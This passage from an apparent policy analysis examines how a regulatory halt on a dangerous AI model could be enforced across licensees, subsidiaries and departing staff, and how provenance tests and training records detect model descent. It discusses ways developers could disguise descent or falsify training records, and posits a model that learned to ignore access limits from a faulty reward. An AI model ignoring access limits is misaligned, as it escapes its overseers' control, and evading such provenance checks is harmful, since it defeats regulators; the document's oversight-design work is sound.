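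This rule would be hard on some customers. A hospital that uses a licensed copy of M to summarise patients' records could keep running it, but could not fine-tune it when a new type of record came into use. Customers would know about the risk when they signed, and would probably pay less for a licence or choose another model. The halt's exception for safety work could cover any safety repairs.

Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 to build Composer 2 shows how many companies can stand between a model's maker and the firm that trains it further. The Chinese company Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by further training an earlier base model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to Microsoft's *FW Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot released the weights under a licence that permits commercial use. VentureBeat reports that Cursor obtained the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under what Moonshot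 called an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users noticed it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. By August 2026 SpaceX owned both Cursor and Composer.

If Kimi K2.5 had crossed a capability trigger, a halt on Moonshot and its affiliates would not have bound Cursor, because Moonshot did not own Cursor and nothing suggests that Cursor was helping it evade anything. American law could still have stopped Cursor's training through a rule that binds anyone who holds the weights. That rule would have applied without proof of a bad motive, and whether or not Cursor had a valid licence.

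### Licensees abroad

The halt is harder to enforce when M's developer is in the United States and the licensee is abroad. In principle, the halt should follow the weights, because M's abilities are the same wherever the computers are. Otherwise, a developer that expected M to fail its test could license it to a friendly foreign firm and buy the improved version later. But an American court may have no power over the licensee, and the licensee's government may see no reason to enforce a foreign halt. Foreign customers might also turn to developers in countries without such rules.

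Export law can sometimes help, because American controls on a product may still apply after it leaves the country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the United States never enforced it, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in the chip rule of 16 November 2026. For now, a halt would have to rely mainly on contracts.

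The developer should therefore license M's weights only to companies that agree to stop training when a halt begins and accept a court or arbitrator that can enforce this agreement. If a licensee breaks the agreement, the developer should end the licence, withhold updates and sue. These measures can make a breach expensive, but the licensee could still keep its copy of the weights. A regulator should hold the developer responsible for including and enforcing the halt clause, but not for a breach it tried to prevent.

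A halt is even harder to enforce after an open release, because the developer has no contract that it can cancel in practice and thousands of people may have the weights. A domestic law could still bind the large companies that build products on them, which would be worthwhile because those companies have the most computing power. It would do little about small users or companies abroad. Training on open weights is best prevented before their release, by testing M first.

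### Hiring a whole team

A company can also acquire much of another developer's recipe by hiring the people who know it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its technology, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. That August Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI, hired some of its researchers and licensed its models, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. Microsoft and Google did not buy the start-ups, which continued as separate companies.

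In 2025 Google made a similar deal, paying a reported $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and license its technology. Meta also hired the chief executive of the data company Scale AI and bought 49% of the company, a stake just below the threshold in the ownership rules. These deals had ordinary commercial motives and involved no halt, but a developer under a halt could use the same structure to pass on M's recipe.

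Competition regulators have judged such deals by their substance rather than their legal form. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team together with its know-how, but cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but closed the matter after national governments withdrew their requests for a review. Germany's competition authority agreed, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review the deal. In the United States, the press reported inquiries into several of these deals.

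A halt could follow the British approach, so that a company counts as M's new developer if it hires a large part of the team that built M and also pays the old developer for a licence, an investment or a promise not to object. Nobody would have to prove an intent to evade the halt. The company could still put the researchers to work on unrelated models, but it could not start a run that the halt would have forbidden their former employer, such as a restart with M's recipe at M's scale.

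This rule would make M's researchers less attractive to a company that wanted them for their knowledge of M. It would also lower the price the developer's investors could get for a team deal. But the restriction applies to a large transaction between companies with lawyers, and individual researchers could still take any job.

### Researchers who leave

Researchers who leave without such a deal are much harder to bind. Many AI companies are in California, where the law voids almost any contract that restrains someone from "a lawful profession, trade, or business". Employers there generally can't enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid former employees to work for a competitor. The main exception is for owners who sell their business. Since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise such clauses in contracts signed elsewhere.

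California's ban on noncompete agreements applies to contracts, so it would not by itself prevent a legislature from restricting researchers through a halt. The reasons for the ban would still count against such a restriction. Someone who has spent ten years learning to train language models may have no other way to earn a similar living. Freedom to leave also allows researchers to quit over safety concerns and work for a more careful company. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI.

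Trade-secret law is narrower. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. M's weights, training tasks and data mixture would probably qualify, and so might the results of failed experiments. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can stop a former employee from using the secrets but can't bar the person from taking a new job. Any conditions the court puts on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. California's courts also reject the argument that a researcher will inevitably use old secrets in a similar job.

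This law protects the owner's business, not the public. If M's developer is happy for a start-up to continue the work, it can give permission or choose not to sue. A halt would therefore need a separate rule that lets a regulator act against the use of M's unpublished recipe files even when the developer doesn't object.

Rule 65 binds employees while they work for the developer, but it does little to stop a former employee from independently training a model for a new company, because that person isn't helping the developer break the order. In *Regal Knitwear*, the Supreme Court cited a 1930 appeals court decision, *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff*, for the principle that an order can't punish people who act independently. In *Alemite*, a man who had worked for his brother later set up his own business, and the order against the brother did not bind him.

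A legislature could bar the people who built M from working on large training runs during the halt, perhaps on full pay from the developer. This would delay the spread of their knowledge. But if the halt lasted for years, their skills would become outdated, and researchers might avoid joining a developer whose next model was likely to cross the trigger. Some staff would leave just before the test. Staff who disagreed with the developer might also stay quiet, because they could no longer leave for a similar job. These drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit of the delay when the start-up has other obstacles to overcome.

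The largest obstacle is computing power. The start-up would need M's data, or something like it, and enough chips for a restart. The Commerce Department's chip rule shows how a regulator could notice such a run. Its licence requirement begins at the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, added up across linked data centres. At 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would take

3×10^26 / (750 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years,

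to repeat M's pre-training. A domestic reporting rule could therefore start much higher. At 10,000 chips the same run would take about 2.4 years, so a rule that required cloud companies to report customers above that level would leave most start-ups alone but identify any serious attempt to rebuild M quickly. The regulator could then test the start-up's model at intervals, whoever worked on it.

### Cases 10 to 12

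The halt should cover the outside firm in case 10 because the firm holds M's weights and is training them, whatever its reason. The halt can't be enforced unless the firm has notice of it, and courts may be unable to reach a foreign licensee, but the fine-tuned copy is still a descendant of M despite these limits on enforcement.

The halt also covers the subsidiary in case 11 without proof of purpose. The regulator needs to show that the developer's group owns at least half of the subsidiary or controls it, and that the planned run reuses M's recipe at a scale likely to reproduce the ability. If the subsidiary planned the run long before M's test, that could show good faith and reduce a penalty, but the run would be just as likely to reproduce M's ability. If the developer owns less than half and has no control, the regulator can still hold the developer to the ban on supplying M's recipe.

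The start-up in case 12 should be free to train models by default. Fifteen people who rely on their own skills are not the developer, and what they remember about M is weak evidence that their first model will be dangerous. The default changes if they take M's weights or training data generated by M, because the lineage rules for weights and outputs apply regardless of purpose. If they take unpublished recipe files, the regulator should treat a run at M's scale as a restart. It should also do so if M's developer has sold the team and a licence as a package.

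Purpose matters only when none of these facts is present and the regulator suspects the start-up is a front. The regulator would then have to show that the developer arranged the departures to continue M's training elsewhere. It could prove this with messages between the founders and their old managers, money from the developer, or a secret promise to buy the start-up later. The timing of the departures alone would not be enough, since a halt on their main project is also an ordinary reason for researchers to leave.

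## Detecting and documenting descent

The rules so far assume that somebody knows where a model came from. But a licensee, subsidiary or start-up might claim to have trained a model from scratch when it started from M's weights or trained the model on M's answers. An inspector can check the claim with a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another, or with a training record, a log the developer keeps during training. Provenance tests work even if the developer kept no records, but they miss some kinds of descent completely.

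### Comparing weights

An inspector who has both models' weights can look for a shared starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the null hypothesis (the assumption that a test tries to rule out) that two models started from independent random weights. Models with unrelated starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

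It is hard to know how closely two unrelated models would match by chance. Training a model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues make substitutes by reordering the finished model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. A reordered version gives exactly the same answers, and training could just as easily have produced it. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable copies.

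The inspector first measures how closely model A's weights match model B's, unit by unit. The inspector then makes T reordered copies of A and measures each of them against B. If k of the copies match B at least as well as A does, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1).

If the models are independent, A is no more likely to match B closely than any of its copies is, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But if B is a fine-tuned version of A, the 57th unit in a layer of B still resembles the 57th unit in that layer of A, and the copies lose that match. If none of 99 copies matches as well as the original, p is 0.01, which means independent models would match this well only 1% of the time. A faster version of the test pairs each unit of A with the most similar unit of B and checks how closely the pairs follow the original order. It needs no copies and can produce much smaller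 p-values.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as in Llama 2's original training. The researchers also tested Miqu, a leaked model of 70 billion weights from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was below 10^−307, so it almost certainly started from Llama 2's weights. Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B had a p-value of 0.57 against Llama 2, as one would expect from a separate training run.

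These p-values are exact only if both models have the same design and nobody has disguised the copy. A second version of the test works across different designs and despite many kinds of disguise, but Zhu and colleagues can't prove how often it gives false alarms. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It can also compare single layers, and it identified which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

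Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published a quicker method in August. It uses only the weights and never runs either model. Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers passing through it. Multiplying a block's output weights by its input weights gives a square table, P. Training pushes P towards a multiple of the identity matrix I (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) in every network of this kind, related or not, so the method subtracts that shared part:

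R = P − (tr P / d) I,

where tr P is the sum of the numbers on P's diagonal and d is its width. The remainder, R, is specific to one training run. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' remainders, which is 1 for identical tables and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. It separated all the descendants from all the independent and distilled models. The descendants included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models and models with an adapter merged into their weights. Among the language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights pruned. The highest score for an independent or distilled model was 0.004.

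Scores for public relatives of Llama 2 7B varied more. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored above 0.99, but Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same design all scored below 0.001. The gap is wide, but the statistical guarantee is weak because scoring higher than n unrelated models gives a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1), which is 1/8 here. The language-model trial also used only three independent starting models.

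The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it could not link M to a version with extra layers. In a trial on very small networks, hiding a model's descent by pushing its score reliably down to the level of unrelated models reduced its usefulness by 12%, though Thakur and Khoury do not claim that this holds for larger models or other methods of disguise.

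Neither test shows which of two related models came first. The order matters little if the halt covers everything from M's pre-training run. Under a narrower halt, the inspector would also need reliable dates for the files.

### Comparing answers

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so an inspector without legal powers may be able to examine only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only those answers. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and control models, then compares the first token of each reply. The controls resemble the supposed parent in purpose but are not ancestors of the suspect. The test reports descent only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

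Suppose a suspect model agrees with M on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and with the closest control on 1,200 (40%). The difference is nearly eight times the variation expected from the choice of prompts, so the test would be positive for descent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree gave similar results with only 500 prompts. Most models cost little to query, but at a dollar per query, using these prompts would reduce the cost of checking a model from $3,000 to $500.

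Using more prompts reveals more true descendants, but it also reveals weak similarities between models that merely trained on similar text, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts. In the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10% of the flags were correct when the test used only four randomly chosen controls. The published error rates assume that the suspect model's maker isn't trying to avoid detection.

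A different test uses the order in which the original model saw its training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from late in training than to text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for this pattern in a suspect. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain.) The original model's developer supplies training examples and their positions in the run. For each example x, the inspector calculates

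score(x) = log [p_suspect(x) / p_reference(x)],

where the reference is an unrelated model that allows for some texts being easier to predict than others. The inspector then checks whether the scores rise with the examples' positions. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model's scores can match that order only by luck, so the p-value is exact whatever the data contained.

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for each fine-tuned version of the Pythia models and 5 million for each version of OLMo. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. In the three weakest Pythia cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Testing a single suspect is affordable, since 5 million tokens would cost $25 at an illustrative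 price of $5 per million. The test also works on services that return text without probabilities.

Detecting descent is harder if the inspector has only a sample of text and can't query the model that produced it. In that case, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the original developer has to repeat the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in different orders.

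The data order is usually a company secret, so outsiders can't run this test on their own. A regulator could require M's developer to supply it, but would need only part of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing just the relative positions of Wikipedia articles, for example.

### False alarms in a wide search

A test that works well on a single suspected model can still produce mostly false alarms among the models it flags in a large search. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 models, of which 10 are hidden descendants of M. The test detects 80% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. On average, it would flag 8 descendants and about 10 other models.

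| | Descendants of M | Other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 10 | about 18 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 980 | about 982 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flagged models are unrelated to M, because unrelated models greatly outnumber M's descendants. The 90% to 95% that Nikolić and colleagues report comes from collections with a much larger share of descendants, including one in which 383 of 531 models were derived from others. A false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 18,600 of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied on Hugging Face.

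The inspector should therefore use a test of answers only to choose which models to examine further. If a second test also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the 10 false flags to about 0.1. But two tests of answers could easily make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that the original Llama's answers are closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's are, even though only Code Llama descends from Llama 2. Comparing weights is a better second step because similar training data doesn't affect the result, but it can't recover the two descendants that the first test missed.

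### Looking for a teacher

A student with its own starting weights passes every test of shared weights, so finding its teacher requires other evidence. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, published a method in July that examines how a model changed between an earlier checkpoint and a later one. For each candidate teacher's text, they calculate

score = ℓ_earlier − ℓ_later,

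where ℓ is the model's loss on that text, calculated as in distillation. If ℓ falls from 1.2 to 0.9 on one candidate's text and from 1.2 to 1.1 on another's, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, and the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher. The earlier checkpoint is essential, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict.

The method identified the right teacher almost every time when the teacher was known to be among the candidates. In one trial, Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students, and the method chose from four candidate teachers. In another, it chose DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have trained on R1's outputs. As few as 32 training examples left a detectable trace. But when the inspector could see only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. A regulator could require M's developer to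 provide M's full reasoning, which an outsider usually couldn't obtain.

It was harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from half of their trials and set the threshold for detection on one group of models before testing it on another. The method was right in 63 of 76 trials (83%) with new students of familiar teachers, but in only 46 of 76 (61%) with a new teacher. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. M would be a new teacher, but its developer could improve these odds by training a few small students on M's answers under supervision. The inspector could then use those students to set the threshold.

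An earlier checkpoint of the student may not be available outside the company that trained it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that needs only text from the models. The method replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun. It then checks whether the suspected student's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher, allowing for how close the candidates are to each other.

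Jang and colleagues tested their method on 12 public models that various groups had trained further from R1's students. It chose R1 for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. On the mathematics prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method got only three of the 12 right when the earlier checkpoint had already learned from R1. Among students that Jang and colleagues trained themselves, their method detected the teacher for 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, it named none of the remaining candidates. These students were small, and independent groups have not yet repeated the comparison. Shi, Zheng and colleagues developed a related approach in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) but tested it only on image models.

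Detection is less reliable when candidate teachers have trained on one another's outputs. Jang and colleagues found that adding closely related models to the list of candidates sharply reduced how often their method identified the exact teacher. When Rawat and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 ranked first among the possible teachers. When they tested R1, the highest-ranked candidates included OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ. The two families may have learned from each other, or both may have learned from something else. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these findings preliminary.

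The same ambiguity would arise in a halt. If M had learned from an older public model, that model's other students might look like students of M. An inspector should therefore include M's known teachers among the candidates, but even then the test may narrow the answer only to a group of related models.

A developer can make detection easier by watermarking M's outputs. The text-generating software slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can recognise the pattern in a long enough text, and a student trained on the outputs may reproduce it. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can weaken or remove such patterns. If a developer adds a watermark only on the first day of a halt, the answers that rivals have already stored won't carry it.

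Some models have unintended quirks that can carry over to models trained on their answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters more often than other models do, and Rawat and colleagues found traces of this pattern in all four student models they trained on o1's answers. The students scored at least 0.057 on their measure of the pattern, while the control models scored at most 0.037. Because the comparison used only 100 prompts, they treat the trace as a clue, not proof.

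### What the tests miss

The table compares what an inspector needs for each test and the main kinds of descent that it can miss.

| Test | What the inspector needs | Reported accuracy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs out of 210 | Students and restarts |
| Residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Both models' weights, with matching depth and width | Perfect separation on 97 pairs of small models | Students, restarts and changed designs |
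| Matching answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Replies to 500–3,000 prompts, and good controls | 80–90% of derived models found | Heavily changed descendants |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original data order and 100,000 to 5 million tokens of queries | p at most 10^−8 for all but six of over 40 models | Restarts with a new data order |
| Earlier checkpoint (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the student, and the teacher's full answers | 83% for familiar teachers, 61% for new ones | Teachers that hide their reasoning |
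| Sentence patterns (Jang and colleagues) | Text from the student and the candidates | 33 of 38 newly trained students | Teachers missing from the list of candidates |

A restart shares no weights with M, so the weight tests treat it as independent by definition. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by training two models of 7 billion weights on the same data from different random starts. After 18 billion tokens, the exact tests still found no connection, though the more tolerant version gave a p-value of 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. Finding no connection is the right result for a company that wants to know who copied its file. In a halt, however, the restart in case 8 would pass these tests even though it is likely to reproduce M's ability.

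Comparing models' answers doesn't reliably identify a restart of M. A restart may well answer like M because it learned from the same data, but so may an unrelated model trained on similar public text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

The distillation studies also cover only some of the ways a model can learn from M. They tested students fine-tuned to imitate a teacher's text, but not models that learned from a teacher's grades or, as in case 7, from its text in pre-training. Even for ordinary distillation, Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it. They found that enough later fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify.

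### Keeping a training record

Tests miss some connections between models, but a developer can record them during training. For each run, it should identify the parent checkpoints or state that the run began from random weights. It should list the data sources and say which of them another model generated, graded or selected. It should also record the code, settings, random seeds, total computation and computers used. With this record, an inspector could recognise a restart by comparing its data and training tasks with M's.

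The record can identify files by cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The inspector can therefore confirm that a checkpoint is the one in the record by recalculating its hash.

Thakur and Khoury note that a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights, so hashes alone can't show that one model descends from another. The record connects them by listing the parent's hash beside the child's. An inspector can follow these entries from a finished model back to its random starting weights. The developer could also send the regulator a hash of each day's entries. The regulator would learn nothing about their contents from the hash, but could use it later to check that they had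 not changed.

A developer could still write false entries in the first place. One way to detect this is to compare the recorded computation with what the chips could have performed. As calculated earlier, 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform about 3×10^26 operations in 87 days. If the record for those chips accounts for only 2×10^26, the missing 10^26 operations would be enough to repeat all of M's reinforcement learning. The developer should have to explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause such as broken chips or customers using the machines.

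A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, deposits their hashes with the regulator and stores the encrypted files where it can't alter them. The inspector randomly chooses a segment between two consecutive checkpoints, loads the first, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second. Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

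If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose a developer divides a run of 4×10^26 operations into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. Repeating 60 segments chosen at random would expose the fraud about 95% of the time and would take 2.4×10^25 operations, or 6% of the original run. If only one segment is false, the same check would find it only 6% of the time. Random checks therefore work best against large falsehoods, such as a secret starting checkpoint or a long stretch of training on M's answers.

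The repeated segment won't match the original exactly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a slightly different order and the resulting rounding differences grow as training continues. The inspector has to allow for small differences, which gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pre-training because the model generates its own attempts, so the record must include the attempts and their scores.

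*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes methods for "proof of training data", in which a developer convinces an inspector that particular data produced particular weights. The developer commits to its random seed in advance, so that it can't search for a convenient one afterwards. A model also temporarily fits recent training examples unusually well, so if a batch is recorded as coming just before a checkpoint, the inspector can check whether that checkpoint predicts the batch better than it otherwise would. Hidden extra data is harder to find, because the inspector doesn't know which text to test.

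The training-order test of 2025 builds on a similar effect but can find traces of the order long after the examples appeared, even in a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. It can therefore check a record against the finished model without repeating any training. Kuditipudi and colleagues used it to find a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a public research model. The model was documented as trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, but the test strongly indicated that it was trained on the original version (p = 10^−60). The mistake was probably innocent, but a deliberately falsified record would produce the same result.

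If a developer didn't save the checkpoints and data order during training, nobody can recover them from the finished model after the halt begins. So the rule should require records for every large run from the start, before anyone knows which model will cross the trigger. Storage would be expensive but manageable. Saving everything needed to resume training takes roughly 14 bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would take about 14 petabytes. A developer could save fewer checkpoints, but the segments of training between them would be longer.

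### Who has to prove descent

When the evidence of descent is incomplete, whether a run continues depends on who has the burden of proof. The run continues if the inspector has to prove descent, but if the developer has to prove that the run is outside the lineage, it stops until the developer does so.

Putting the burden of proof on the inspector protects companies with no connection to M, but it gives every developer a reason to keep poor records. It would also make the halt largely ineffective against restarts, since no provenance test is designed to find them. Even among descendants that share M's weights, a test that detects 80% of them would leave the other 20% outside the halt.

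Putting the burden of proof on the developer reverses the incentive, because developers then need good records to keep training. But it also harms honest developers with poor records. Suppose 5% of the 990 unrelated models in the earlier example had incomplete records. A rule that stopped further training of every model with incomplete records would wrongly stop about 50 of them, compared with 10 false flags from the test. Many of these developers would be small groups that had never expected an inspection. If the rule applied only to M's developer, which might have 20 large runs in progress, 5% would be a single run.

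The burden of proof should therefore depend on who is training. Before a large run starts or resumes, M's developer and the other companies in its group should have to show that the run falls outside the lineage. They have the files, they know what M was, and they have the most to gain from an incomplete record. If the parent checkpoint or the main data sources are missing from the record, the regulator should treat the run as covered. The developer should have to document the data sources it chose and the checks it made, but not stray text by M from the public web.

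For everyone else, the regulator should need some evidence before it can demand the training record and, if necessary, a comparison of weights. A positive provenance test, a licence for M's weights or a group of M's former researchers with enough chips for a restart would count. Such evidence should not be enough to stop the run, because many flags in a wide search are false. Thakur and Khoury say that their score isn't a legal determination and that investigators should combine it with release records and human review.

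Neither company will want to give its weights to the other, so the comparison needs a neutral place. A third party could run it on isolated computers and report only the result. The suspected company should be able to challenge the choice of control models and ask for a second test with a different method. If it refuses to provide either its record or its weights, the regulator could reasonably treat the refusal as evidence of descent.

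## Four definitions compared on twelve cases

A regulator could define what the halt on M covers in at least four ways. Definition A follows M's descent through weights, B adds outputs, and C adds the recipe. Definition D ignores descent and forbids any run that is likely to reach the capability trigger. To keep the comparison fair, we assume that each definition binds the same companies and people, called the bound persons: the developer, any company that its group half owns or controls, anyone in the country who holds M's weights, and anyone who acquires M's weights or unpublished recipe.

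### The four texts

- A (weights): No bound person may train or merge M, any checkpoint saved during M's training, or any model whose weights come wholly or partly from one of these.
- B (weights and outputs): The ban in A also covers any model that a bound person trains substantially on M's outputs, including text, token probabilities, grades and tasks, if that person knows or could easily find out that they came from M.
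- C (weights, outputs and recipe): The ban in B also covers any run from random weights that reuses most of M's training data or tasks and has a planned total of more than half of M's computation, if the developer, a company in its group or a successor to M's recipe carries it out.
- D (forecast): No bound person may start or continue a training run that has more than a 10% chance of producing a model that crosses the capability trigger.

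The regulator would have to choose the figures and explain "substantially" and "most". Half of M's computation would be 2×10^26 operations.

Definition A's great advantage is that it depends on a fact, which file a training run loads. The developer knows this before the run begins, and an inspector can check it against the training record or by comparing weights. Nobody is likely to break A by accident, and the developer's other work can continue.

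But under A, the developer's easiest next step is to train a new model on M's outputs. B rules this out and adds little work, because the developer already needs to know what goes into its training data.

B still lets the developer train M again from random weights, so the halt would delay a well-equipped company by a few months at most. Of the three rules based on descent, only C can make the halt last as long as the regulator intends.

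The case for D is that it targets the reason for the halt. It exempts M's harmless relatives and covers a dangerous model unrelated to M. It also avoids arguments about what belongs to a recipe or how much of M's text counts as substantial.

### The verdicts

The table gives the result under each definition before testers release any model. It assumes that the developer in cases 1 and 2 plans to train as far as it did with M, and that 20% of the training data is a substantial share.

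| Case | A: weights | B: and outputs | C: and recipe | D: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoint at 60% of pre-training | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2. New reinforcement learning on M's base | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 3. Further training of M | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 4. Merge of M with a sibling | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends on the forecast |
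| 5. Existing sibling | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends on the forecast |
| 6. Small student of M | Free | Stopped | Stopped | Depends on the forecast |
| 7. New model with 20% of its data from M | Free | Stopped | Stopped | Depends on the forecast |
| 8. Restart without M's outputs | Free | Free | Stopped | Stopped |
| 9. Smaller model of a different design | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 10. Outside firm fine-tunes a licensed copy | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
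| 11. Subsidiary uses M's recipe | Free | Free | Stopped | Stopped |
| 12. Start-up founded by 15 former staff | Free | Free | Free | Free |

D does worst on the merge in case 4. The merged model might well score below the trigger if M's share of it is small, and merging may not count as a training run. D applies to each model separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the developer could still recover M.

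D may do better than the other definitions on the sibling in case 5. The sibling already exists, so testers can measure its ability, and a light product update is unlikely to change that ability much. Under A, B and C, the developer has to wait for testers to release the sibling first.

Forecasts are much less useful for models that learn from M's outputs. The student's small size suggests it will stay below the trigger, but learning from M is a reason to expect the opposite. It would be easier to train the student under supervision and test it than to forecast the result. In case 7, nobody can say in advance how much M's fifth of the data will add to a large new model, but B and C still give a firm answer.

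Cases 8 and 11 involve the same kind of run by different companies. Under both C and D, the halt covers this kind of run because M was a full-scale trial of the recipe.

All four definitions stop the licensee in case 10, but D restricts it far more. A large AI company that licensed M for a single product could continue all its unrelated training under A, while under D it would have to stop every one of its runs that might reach the trigger. A regulator could avoid this wider restriction by applying the halt only to the licensee's copies of M, but that would bring back A's test of shared weights.

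### Missed and wrongly stopped runs

The number of cases each definition gets wrong depends on what made M dangerous. If M's dangerous ability came mostly from pre-training, the models in every case except 9 and 12 are probably dangerous. If reinforcement learning created the ability, the existing sibling in case 5 is probably harmless too.

The problem could also be a behavior, such as a habit of ignoring access limits that M learned from a faulty reward. Suppose the developer has repaired the reward for cases 1 and 2, the sibling never trained on the faulty version, and the restarts in cases 8 and 11 still use it. Then the seven runs in cases 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11 have the fault.

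| Cause of the halt | A: weights | B: and outputs | C: and recipe | D: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability from pre-training | 4 missed, 0 wrongly stopped | 2 missed, 0 wrongly stopped | 0 missed, 0 wrongly stopped | 0–4 missed, 0 wrongly stopped |
| Ability from reinforcement learning | 4 missed, 1 wrongly stopped | 2 missed, 1 wrongly stopped | 0 missed, 1 wrongly stopped | 0–3 missed, 0–1 wrongly stopped |
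| Conduct from a faulty reward | 4 missed, 3 wrongly stopped | 2 missed, 3 wrongly stopped | 0 missed, 3 wrongly stopped | 7 missed, 0 wrongly stopped |

D misses all seven faulty runs in the last row because it forecasts abilities, and a habit isn't an ability. None of the four definitions covers the smaller model in case 9. The rule suggested earlier for bad conduct, which covers models trained with the suspected reward or environment, would include that model if the developer trained it with the same reward.

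C's good result assumes that a restart brings the ability back, which has a 2/3 chance by the earlier rough estimate. If the ability doesn't return, C wrongly stops cases 8 and 11, while B correctly allows them. On average, B misses 1.33 dangerous runs in these two cases and C wrongly stops 0.67 harmless ones. B would be the better choice only if wrongly stopping a run did more than twice as much harm as missing a dangerous one. That is hard to believe for an ability to help build biological weapons, but it could be true for a less dangerous one.

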